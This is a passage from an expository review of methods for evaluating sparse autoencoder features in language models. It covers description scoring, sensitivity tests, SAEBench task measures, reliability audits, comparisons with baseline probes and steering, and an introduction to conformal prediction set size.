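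The formula that turns predictions into a score also matters. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests formulas by deleting some of a concept's labels, to imitate a description that is too narrow, or by adding false ones, to imitate one that is too broad. Either change should lower the score. On two layers of an image classifier, accuracy never detected the missing labels and recall never detected the extra ones, while correlation detected both in at least 99% of cases.

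### Inputs that fit the description but don't activate the feature

Detection is poor at catching descriptions that are too broad because it uses only passages that activate the feature and random passages. Suppose a feature described as "watermelons" fires on only half of the passages about watermelons. The activating passages all come from that half, so only a random passage about watermelons could reveal the problem. If one passage in 1,000 mentions watermelons, a sample of ten random passages will include one about 1% of the time, so the feature can easily get a perfect score.

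If a feature described as "harmful requests" fires on only some harmful requests, its failure to fire doesn't show that a request is harmless. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to the ones that activate it. For each feature, they collect 15 short activating passages, have GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar passages, and count how many of these activate the feature. They leave the feature's description out of the prompt. In early trials, including it made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many descriptions were too general.

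Their main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They sampled 10,000 features and dropped those that fired too rarely to supply 15 passages or that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened, which left 2,061. Of these, 1,347 had a description score of at least 0.9. Most of the 1,347 were also sensitive, but 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. Ten passages per feature give only a rough estimate. But if the passages are independent and all 1,347 features fire on 90% of matching texts, only about two features would be expected to fire on half or fewer of their ten passages.

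A feature could also fail this test because GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues had annotators, including at least one of the researchers, compare passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. The annotators rated 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate a feature as "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of 24 held-back real examples. These samples were small, but only one of the generated passages seemed unrelated to the feature.

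Wider SAEs (those with more features) had lower average sensitivity. In one family of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the average was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven other sets of SAEs, each with a different design. In the first family, the trend persisted when they controlled for how often features fire. Their filter removed 79% of the features in the widest SAEs and 51% in the 65,000-feature ones, so the comparison covers a smaller and more selected share of the wide SAEs' features.

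Karvonen and colleagues found that description scores generally rise as SAEs grow from 4,000 to 65,000 features. A researcher who picked an SAE by description score would therefore tend to choose a wide one, even though narrow SAEs tend to score higher on sensitivity.

One likely cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, which the sparsity penalty encourages. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature would need both to fire on a passage about pigs. If it learns "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead, only one needs to fire. The second feature still looks like "mammal" to anyone who reads its strongest examples. A feature can also miss cases for no apparent reason. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that might fire on 95% of such words but not the other 5%.

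### Random features with good descriptions

Features from an untrained model can score about as well as features from a trained one, so a high description score does not show that a feature reflects something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for the smallest models. As a control, they replaced the input for each token with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and scores dropped to near chance, so the judge was not just approving everything.

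A random network can still pass on information about which word it received, so an SAE trained on it can find a feature that fires on the word "contract", which is very easy to describe. To test this explanation, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the random models, features at every depth tended to fire on one or a few tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those features stood for more abstract concepts. The description scores didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average description score is not evidence that SAEs learn something from trained models, though they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from them.

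*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) applied the same idea to the SAE itself, using a trained language model but restricting what the SAE could learn. In one version, the decoder's directions started at random and had to stay within about 37 degrees of where they began. This SAE's features got an average description score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE of the same design. Guessing would score 0.50, because the test had equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages.

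This result is less damaging to description scores than it first appears. A description score depends only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. The restricted SAE's encoder was free to learn, so its features could come to fire on sensible sets of passages even though their directions stayed close to random. The more relevant comparison is the version in which Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder's weights at random values and trained only the firing thresholds and the decoder. About 30% of those features still scored above 0.7, whereas the ordinary SAE's features averaged 0.90. The score does seem to be higher when the encoder is trained, but it can't show that the SAE has found the directions the model uses. Both comparisons come from a single run with 200 features per SAE.

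Small differences between ordinary SAEs are also hard to interpret. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) compared three SAE designs on each of two language models while varying the text corpus, the passages drawn from it, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. Across all four scores, these choices together accounted for more of the variation than the SAE design did. For detection on the larger model, the corpus alone accounted for 50% of the variation and the design for 11%.

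Averages hid much of this variation. On the smaller model, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, while individual features moved up and down the ranking. Some of that movement may be legitimate, since a feature for programming terms should look different on code than on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues also compared two collections of general web text, and the top ten features by simulation score overlapped less than two random selections would. Redrawing passages from a single corpus could change the ranking just as much. If an SAE scores a few hundredths higher than one from another paper, that is therefore weak evidence of a better design unless both papers used the same procedure.

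### Contrasting stories in place of a judge

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) use neither descriptions nor judges in *CE-Bench*. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects. The two stories in each pair treat the same subject in sharply different ways. For example, one might present a lighthouse as a refuge and the other as a threat. Evaluating an SAE then requires no further calls to an outside language model.

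For each pair, they average every feature's activation over each story, which gives two lists of numbers, $V_1$ and $V_2$. They then compute

$$C=|V_1-V_2|,\qquad D=|(V_1+V_2)-I_{\text{avg}}|$$

where $I_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of $V_1+V_2$ over all the story pairs. *C* shows which features distinguish the two stories, and *D* shows which respond unusually strongly or weakly to the subject. After rescaling both lists, they take the largest entry of each as the contrastive score and the independence score.

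For an SAE with three features, ignoring the rescaling, if $V_1$ is (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and $V_2$ is (0.1, 0.2, 0.4), then *C* is (0.8, 0, 0.1) and the contrastive score is 0.8. The first feature might stand for safety. If $I_{\text{avg}}$ is (0.9, 0.3, 0.2), then *D* is (0.1, 0.1, 0.7) and the independence score is 0.7. The third feature might stand for lighthouses, since it is active in both stories but rarely elsewhere.

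The final CE-Bench score adds the two numbers and subtracts a quarter of a sparsity term. Across 48 SAEs, it had a rank correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's description scores. Gulko and colleagues chose the weight that gave the best agreement on those same SAEs, so the 0.71 is partly a result of fitting. Without the sparsity term, the correlation was 0.55, which better indicates how much the stories contribute.

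Agreement with SAEBench is also limited validation, because CE-Bench may share SAEBench's weaknesses. CE-Bench scores, like description scores, rise with the width of the SAE. Gulko and colleagues take this as a sign that wider SAEs separate concepts better, but each score uses only the largest value across the SAE's features, and an SAE with 65,000 features has more chances to produce a large value than one with 4,000. A high score shows that at least one feature responds strongly to the contrast or the subject, but not that this feature responds to nothing else or that the other features are interpretable.

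### Several descriptions for one feature

Standard scoring gives each feature one description. If the feature is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several concepts, the description may cover only one of them or be so vague that it covers them all. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) allows five descriptions per feature. PRISM collects about 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a feature's activations. A separate model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm uses these lists to sort the passages into five groups. A language model then describes each group from its 20 most strongly activating passages.

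To measure polysemanticity, Kopf and colleagues convert the five descriptions into lists of numbers and compute the average cosine similarity between them. The less similar the descriptions are, the more polysemantic the feature appears. An earlier method had labelled one neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic", but the new descriptions of it mentioned quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. For another feature, nearly every description mentioned units of time. A human rater's judgements of polysemanticity correlated closely with the automatic scores, but the rater was one of the researchers and judged only six features.

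Kopf and colleagues also test whether the descriptions are accurate. They generate texts that match a description and use the AUC to measure how well the feature's activation separates those texts from control texts. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85, while the single description from an earlier method averaged 0.64.

That comparison favours PRISM because it uses the best of PRISM's five descriptions but has only one from the earlier method. When Kopf and colleagues gave neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still averaged 0.65, about the same as the earlier method's one genuine description. Averaging all five of PRISM's descriptions is fairer, and gives 0.65 for the real descriptions and 0.52 for the mismatched ones. The real descriptions are therefore informative, but a typical one is about as accurate as the earlier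 method's. PRISM did worse on SAE features, where the best of five averaged only 0.57 for one model and 0.54 for another.

Norrenbrock and colleagues cite PRISM when they object to text-based measures. Their hypothetical feature for black things and brown things shows how PRISM could go wrong. It might group passages about black and brown objects together, because another model represents their meanings as similar, and then describe the group as "dark". Even if it separated them, the descriptions "black objects" and "brown objects" would be similar enough to make the feature look monosemantic. Both steps depend on how other models represent the words, and neither tests whether the network being studied processes the two colours differently.

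How much this matters depends on what the description is for. If the feature fires almost only on black and brown things, "dark" is a good summary of when it fires. The description misleads when someone uses it to explain the network's decisions, because it makes interference look reasonable, as when a black bird raises the scores of brown classes.

Text-based measures can also make the opposite mistake, treating a feature as polysemantic when it represents a single concept that has no name. If a model has 50 features and assigns five to each of 1,000 classes, each feature serves 100 classes on average. Norrenbrock and colleagues doubt that a person could name one concept equally important to all of them. They propose checking for both mistakes by splitting the feature and testing whether the model's predictions improve.

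## Testing features by what they can be used for

Task-based tests measure how useful a feature is for downstream tasks, whether or not anyone can describe the feature. Karvonen and colleagues built several of these tests into SAEBench and applied them to more than 200 SAEs. Norrenbrock and colleagues test split features with another measure of usefulness, the size of conformal prediction sets.

### Recognising a concept from a few features

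The simplest test, k-sparse probing, measures how well a few of an SAE's features can identify a concept. Suppose the concept is "written in French". Karvonen and colleagues run 4,000 labelled texts through the language model and the SAE, and average each feature's activation over each text. They pick the *k* features whose averages differ most between French texts and the rest, train a logistic regression on those features alone, and measure its accuracy on 1,000 new texts. They repeat this for 35 classification tasks, which cover subjects such as professions, product categories, programming languages and news topics.

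Their main results use *k* = 1, so a high score means a single feature is usually enough to tell texts with the concept from texts without it. The feature may still respond to other things. As Chanin points out, the classifier can learn its own threshold for each feature, so firing too often doesn't lower the score. A feature that fires strongly on French and weakly on Italian could get a perfect score for detecting French.

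All the SAEs scored higher than the 0.65 reached by applying the same procedure directly to the dimensions of the model's activations. But the SAEs' scores fell within a narrow range, so the test was of limited use for choosing between them.

### Deleting a concept

Two other tests set features to zero to remove a concept. This is more demanding than using features to recognise the concept, because the concept disappears only if the researcher has found all the features that carry it.

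Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on misleading data. In one version, the data are short biographies of professors and nurses. Karvonen and colleagues train the classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. They then find the features that contribute most to a probe for gender, set them to zero, and test the classifier on a balanced set with men and women in both professions. The score is

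$$\mathrm{SCR}=\frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy before the deletion, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is the accuracy after it, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession directly. If these are 0.62, 0.74 and 0.92, the deletion has closed 0.12 of a gap of 0.30, and the SCR is 0.40. A high score means that the deleted features carried much of the information about gender and little of the information about profession.

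Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) doesn't need misleading data. For a set of classes, such as five professions, the researchers train one yes-or-no probe per class. They delete the features that matter most to one class and measure how far the accuracy of every probe falls, then do the same for the other classes. If $d_{ij}$ is the fall in the probe for class *j* after they delete the features for class *i*, then

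$$\mathrm{TPP}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\, d_{ij}-\operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\, d_{ij}$$

Suppose deleting the "dentist" features lowers the dentist probe's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.75 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.02 on average. If the other classes give the same results, the TPP is 0.18. (The formula printed in SAEBench has the opposite sign, but the text treats a larger fall in the targeted probe as better.) A fall of 0.50 in the targeted probe and 0.32 in the others would also give 0.18, so you can't tell from the score alone how much the deletion damaged the other probes.

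Both scores depend on how many features the researcher deletes. Karvonen and colleagues tried numbers from 5 to 500 and focused on 20, few enough for a person to inspect by hand. The best results usually came from Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct the activations from each of several nested subsets of their features. These SAEs were slightly worse than some others at reconstruction, which is how SAE designs are usually compared.

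For most other designs, SCR fell as the SAE grew wider, although description scores rose. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that wide SAEs split a concept among several narrower features. If so, deleting a fixed number of features would remove less of the concept, but SCR still fell with width when they varied that number.

Like Heap and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs from trained and random language models. Sparse probing and SCR scores were clearly higher for the trained model, but TPP scores were higher for the random one. They caution against concluding much from the TPP result, because TPP measures changes from the probes' initial accuracy, which was lower for the random model.

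### Changing one fact and leaving others alone

RAVEL ("Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models") tests whether features separate different facts about the same thing. A language model completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France". Karvonen and colleagues use the SAE to encode the words "Paris" and "Tokyo", copy some of the feature activations from Tokyo to Paris, and feed the decoded result back into the model. Ideally, the model now completes the sentence with "Japan" but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". They train a mask on 7,000 examples to select which features to copy, then test it on another 3,000.

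The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, and the isolation score measures how well the other facts stay the same. The overall disentanglement score is the average of the two. If the SAE reconstructs activations accurately, copying nothing would score about 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, so an overall score of 0.5 need not indicate any separation.

One widely used SAE scored 0.71 in Chanin's tests. Karvonen and colleagues got 0.87 from a method that learns its own directions from labelled examples, and they treat this score as a practical upper limit. A high score shows that some set of features can change a fact selectively, though the set may be large. The test also covers only six kinds of fact, three about cities and three about Nobel laureates.

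### Steering the output

To steer a model with a feature, researchers usually add the feature's direction to the model's activations:

$$x' = x+\alpha\, m\, v$$

Here *x* is the original activation vector, *v* is the feature's decoder direction, *m* is the feature's maximum activation on a sample of text, and *α* sets the strength. If *α* is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model's output stops making sense or no longer answers the user.

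*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) combines these considerations into one score. A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. For each concept, the researchers use five instructions to choose the best steering strength and five others to measure the score.

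Wang and colleagues used this score in their October 2025 comparison of description and steering. They tested 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity, and steered with 100 features from each. The rank correlation of 0.30 reported earlier has a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 features active at a time, and −0.22 among those with about 520 active. Each group had 15 SAEs, so the negative value could easily be due to chance.

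The correlation that vanished when they selected the best features for steering was between each SAE's description score and its percentage improvement from the selection, rather than its resulting steering score. They picked features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its likeliest next words. On the smallest model, this raised the average steering score from 0.13 to 0.33. The correlation between description score and percentage improvement was −0.07. An SAE that steers well from the start has less room for a large percentage improvement. Description scores therefore don't predict the benefit of selection, but they might still predict how well the selected features steer.

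### How repeatable the scores are

Chanin, also a SAEBench author, audited six of its measures in May 2026: the description score, k-sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and sae-probes, a larger version of k-sparse probing. The larger version replaces the original five datasets with 113 that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and tunes each classifier by cross-validation.

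Chanin first ran every test five times on the same SAE, which had 65,000 features. Only the random seed changed, so any difference between runs was noise. The table gives each test's average score, the standard deviation as a percentage of that average, and the smallest difference between two SAEs that a researcher could trust after one run on each.

| Measure | Average score | Variation between seeds | Smallest reliable difference |
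|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Description score | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| k-sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 deleted | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 deleted | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 deleted | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

The last column comes from a *t*-test. If one run has standard deviation *s*, the difference between two independent runs has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*, the 95% threshold is 2.78 times $s\sqrt{2}$, or about 3.93*s*. For TPP with 50 features deleted, *s* is 0.021 and the threshold is 0.083. With a single run of each SAE, the second would have to score nearly twice as high as the first to count as better. Averaging several runs lowers the threshold.

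RAVEL's score is stable partly because it averages two other scores, cause and isolation. Each of these varied by nearly 0.02 between seeds, but their average varied by only 0.001, so one must have risen by almost as much as the other fell. A researcher who reports only the cause score would see the larger variation.

### Scores during training

To see whether the scores also track quality, Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each, two of them Matryoshka SAEs and two with a simpler design. Chanin saved 28 snapshots of each SAE during training and ran the tests on the snapshots.

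With 500 features deleted, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, as if the SAEs were getting worse. TPP fell for all four SAEs when the test deleted 50 or more features, but rose for all four when it deleted 10 or fewer. Even with 10 features deleted, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, SCR fell for two of the four.

A falling score doesn't prove that the measure is at fault. SAE training optimises reconstruction and sparsity, and an SAE could get better at both while spreading each concept over more features. But sae-probes, RAVEL's overall score and the description score all rose over the same period, and it is hard to see why they would if the SAEs were getting worse at separating concepts.

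Researchers more often need to compare SAEs that differ in one small setting. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed only in how many nested subsets each training step used, with three seeds per variant. For each of 34 scores, Chanin calculated how much of the variation came separately from the choice of variant, the seed and fluctuations between snapshots.

Only seven scores separated the variants reliably, meaning the choice of variant accounted for over 20% of the variation. Three of these measured how well the SAE reconstructs activations, and a fourth was the share of features that ever fire. The other three were RAVEL's overall score and sae-probes with one feature and with five. With SCR and TPP at 10 deleted features, each training seed produced a different winner. If the winners were random, this would happen 38% of the time, so the result is consistent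 with a single run of either test being unable to pick the best variant.

A score that doesn't separate the variants is at fault only if they differ in quality. Ranking them by reconstruction error gave the same order for every seed, but they could still represent concepts equally well. Either way, the comparison shows that most of these scores can't guide a choice between such variants.

Chanin also checked whether the scores agreed on which SAEs were better, using Spearman's rank correlation, which has the same range as Kendall's. For the first four SAEs, which were very different, the average correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44. For the four similar variants it was 0.08, or almost no agreement. Even the rankings from k-sparse probing with one feature and with ten conflicted, with a correlation of −0.4. Each ranking contains only four SAEs, so the individual correlations are rough,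 but the averages cover 30 scores for the first four SAEs and 17 for the similar variants.

### Checking scores against known features

SynthSAEBench, which Chanin helped to develop, supplies ground truth in the form of artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions:

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i d_i+b$$

Each $d_i$ is a random direction, $c_i$ is its strength on a given example (usually zero), and *b* is a constant. To imitate how concepts nest, 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. A feature in a tree can fire only if its parent does, as "pig" should imply "mammal". The other 5,504 features are outside these trees.

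Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs and seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 features, enough for roughly the 4,096 most common true ones. One measure of their real quality was the average alignment between each SAE direction and the true direction paired with it. Another was how closely the firing of each SAE feature matched that of its best-matching true feature. Chanin then built artificial versions of three tests, with tasks such as recognising whether feature 1,347 was active, and checked whether SAEs with higher test scores were really better. Descriptions and RAVEL need real language, so this method can't check them.

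Sparse probing did best. Its rank correlation with the alignment of directions was 0.70 when the probe used one feature to recognise one true feature, and 0.87 when it used 16 features to recognise combinations of true features. Average alignment ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, but when the probe used 16 features to recognise single true features, it was over 99% accurate for nearly every SAE, so that version of the test can't show which of the good SAEs is best.

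SCR scores had a correlation of 0.65 with SAE quality when 10 features were deleted and −0.64 when 500 were deleted, so at the higher setting better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with 10 deleted, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than an "oracle" that used the true directions and activations. On three altered versions of the artificial data, the correlation at 10 deletions ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though each correlation was based on only five trained SAEs.

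TPP's correlation was −0.03 with 10 features deleted and 0.60 with 500. Given the earlier results, TPP has no good setting. With 10 deleted, the score rose during training, but it varied by 39% between seeds and did not track the true directions. With 500 deleted, it was fairly repeatable and did track them, but fell during training. The two results at 500 aren't strictly comparable, since 500 features are 12% of an artificial SAE and 1.5% of the SAEs in the training experiment.

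Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the tests. However, sae-probes can't detect when features have the wrong directions, while SCR and TPP can. In another check, Chanin shuffled a real SAE's decoder, so each feature fired on the same texts as before but had another feature's direction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and the description score at 0.790, because neither test uses the directions. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290. A good sae-probes score is therefore evidence about when features fire, and a researcher who wants to steer with the features also needs a test that uses their directions.

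The audit's training experiments used only one language model, Gemma 2 2B, and its main artificial data came from one design. That data consists of sparse sums of fixed directions, the structure SAEs assume. If real activations are organised differently, a score could pass the check on this data and still mislead. Chanin accepts that passing every check doesn't prove a measure correct for real language models.

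### Losing to simple baselines

Even a perfectly reliable score would only compare SAEs with one another. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE features improve classification over methods that don't use an SAE. On their 113 datasets, they trained probes on up to 128 SAE features and compared them with five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied to the model's original activations.

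One study imitated a researcher choosing among methods by picking whichever did best on validation data and measuring its AUC on test data, both with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

This result is weak evidence against the features. An SAE calculates its features from the activations, so they can't contain information that the activations lack. With enough labelled examples, logistic regression can find a useful direction without the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's "true" features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

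Good features should help more when labels are scarce or unreliable, because they narrow the directions a probe has to search. The researchers therefore cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes gave no improvement on average in any of these conditions. They also tended to do worse than logistic regression on eight datasets where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts.

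In one of those failures, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The feature didn't fire on the French phrase at all, so it represented something closer to the English words than to the concept of a living room. That is a defect for anyone who wants to detect the concept, and it would be one even if logistic regression had failed too.

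In another case, an SAE feature had an advantage on a dataset of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. Many of the labels appear to be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed this because a feature that fires on ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, though they later found that logistic regression could also expose the errors. They treated the majority answer of three language models as correct. Where the dataset's label differed from that answer, the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. The two methods had about the same overall accuracy, so the feature must have done worse on the other sentences.

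Wu and colleagues compared SAEs with simple methods on both recognition and steering. They took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features and had a language model write examples of each one. The supervised methods could learn from 144 labelled examples per concept. The simplest, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it and uses the result as a direction. These are average results over two sizes of model and two layers of each:

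| Method | Recognition (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

On recognition, the main problem with the SAE was finding the right feature. When Wu and colleagues chose a feature using the labelled examples instead of the published descriptions, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They attribute the SAE's poor results partly to those descriptions. But 0.917 isn't impressive on this test, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

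Choosing features this way did not improve steering. The gap between recognition and steering was even clearer for the linear probe, which was among the best methods at recognising concepts but worse than the SAE at steering.

Developers train language models to follow instructions, so a prompt steering a model better than an SAE feature does is weak evidence about the feature's quality. Losing to difference in means is more informative, because that method and SAE steering both add a single direction to the same activations. That result suggests that the SAE's directions were worse for steering, or that researchers had matched them to the wrong concepts.

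Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched SAE features to the tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. After removing rare tags and features with little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches for each forum. When they steered with these features, the scores on several forums reached the level Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, though prompting remained better. Dropping the filter for effect on the output made only a modest difference, so the features that best matched a tag could usually also make the model write about its topic.

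This is a partial answer to AxBench, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested the concepts that best fitted the SAE, while Wu and colleagues sampled from a broad list. The tags were also easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. The LoRA figure comes from the original 500 concepts, so it is fairer to compare features with prompting on the same tags. In that comparison, features nearly matched prompting on how well the concept appeared in the text, but they did more harm to the rest of the response. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for every feature, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept, so that can't explain the difference.

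Losing to a baseline is therefore evidence against using SAE features for that task, but it is evidence against the features themselves only if good features would have won. A researcher could check this with SynthSAEBench by giving a probe the true features, giving logistic regression the raw activations, and comparing them with the same number of labels. If the true features also lost, the task could not be used to distinguish good features from bad ones. If they won clearly, an SAE that lost on the same task would have missed something useful.

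## How conformal prediction works and what set size says about information

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's output into a set of labels that contains the true one at a rate the researcher chooses, such as 80%. A classifier with poor features needs larger sets to reach that rate than one with informative features, so Norrenbrock and colleagues test split features by average set size.

### From calibration scores to a prediction set

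Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, needs a trained classifier and a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that the classifier did not see during training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x,y)$, a number that is high when label *y* fits input *x* badly.
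2. Calculate the score of the true label for each of the *n* calibration examples.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$. Here *α* is the share of misses the researcher will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, calculate the score of every possible label and include each label whose score is at or below the threshold:

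$$C(x)=\{y : s(x,y)\le \hat q\}$$

Suppose a classifier distinguishes four species of bird, and a label's score is one minus the probability the classifier gives it. On nine calibration photographs, the true labels have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For 80% coverage, *α* is 0.2, and the threshold is the eighth-smallest score, 0.70, because 10 × 0.8 = 8. A label is included in the prediction set if its probability is at least 0.30.

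The classifier then sees a new photograph and gives probabilities of 0.45 for Western Gull, 0.35 for California Gull, 0.12 for Arctic Tern and 0.08 for Mallard. The scores are 0.55, 0.65, 0.88 and 0.92, so the set contains the two gulls. Other coverage levels give other sets for the same photograph:

| Coverage | Position | Threshold | Labels in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 0.40 | none |
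| 70% | 7 | 0.55 | Western Gull |
| 80% | 8 | 0.70 | both gulls |
| 90% | 9 | 0.90 | both gulls and Arctic Tern |
| 95% | 10 | no limit | all four |

In the last row, the position is ten but there are only nine scores. Nine examples are too few for 95% coverage, so the procedure has to include every label. The empty set in the first row is also valid, because at 60% coverage the procedure is allowed to miss the correct label on 40% of photographs, and those misses fall on the ones where no label has a high probability.

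### The coverage guarantee

If the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, the prediction set contains the true label with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. If no two scores are equal, there is also an upper limit:

$$1-\alpha\ \le\ P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\ \le\ 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

Examples are exchangeable when every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, which is a weaker requirement than independence. If a researcher calibrates on photographs from gardens and tests on photographs from the coast, the examples are not exchangeable and the guarantee no longer applies.

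The proof starts by adding the score of the new photograph's true label to the nine calibration scores. If the ten photographs are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to be in any of the ten positions, from lowest to highest. The true label is in the set exactly when its score is among the eight lowest, which has a probability of 8/10. The formula uses *n* + 1 because the new score is counted along with the *n* calibration scores. With *n* instead, a researcher who wanted 95% coverage from nine examples would take the ninth score as the threshold and get only 90%.

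The proof does not require the classifier to be good. Angelopoulos and Bates consider scores that are pure noise. Each set is then a random selection of labels, just large enough to reach the chosen coverage. With 200 species and 80% coverage, the average set would contain 160 species. Correct coverage is therefore no evidence that a classifier or its features are good, and a researcher has to look at set size instead.

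The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. Coverage could be 95% on the easiest two thirds of the photographs and 50% on the rest, and still be 80% overall. Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, note that no useful method can guarantee the chosen coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the data.

### Two ways to score a label

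The score in the bird example is THR (short for "threshold"). If $\hat p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to label *y*, then

$$s_{\text{THR}}(x,y)=1-\hat p(y\mid x)$$

Adaptive prediction sets (APS) use the summed probability of all labels at least as likely as *y*, including *y* itself:

$$s_{\text{APS}}(x,y)=\sum_{y'\,:\,\hat p(y'\mid x)\,\ge\,\hat p(y\mid x)}\hat p(y'\mid x)$$

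For the new photograph, the APS scores are 0.45, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00. A common variant counts only a random fraction *U* of the label's own probability, so the score for Arctic Tern becomes 0.80 + 0.12*U*. If the threshold were 0.85, Arctic Tern would enter the set whenever *U* was below about 0.42, and the same photograph would sometimes get two labels and sometimes three.

THR applies one probability cut-off to every input and gives the smallest sets on average. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that it tends to cover hard groups of inputs too rarely and easy ones too often. APS reduces this imbalance but usually gives larger sets. Correia and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and tuned them separately for each score. With ordinary training, the sets at 90% coverage had 3.0 labels on average with THR and 4.5 with APS. At 99% coverage,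 the averages were 19.7 and 26.0. Set sizes are comparable only if they come from the same classes, score and coverage.

### Average set size and observed fuzziness

For *m* test examples, the average set size is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|C(x_i)|$$

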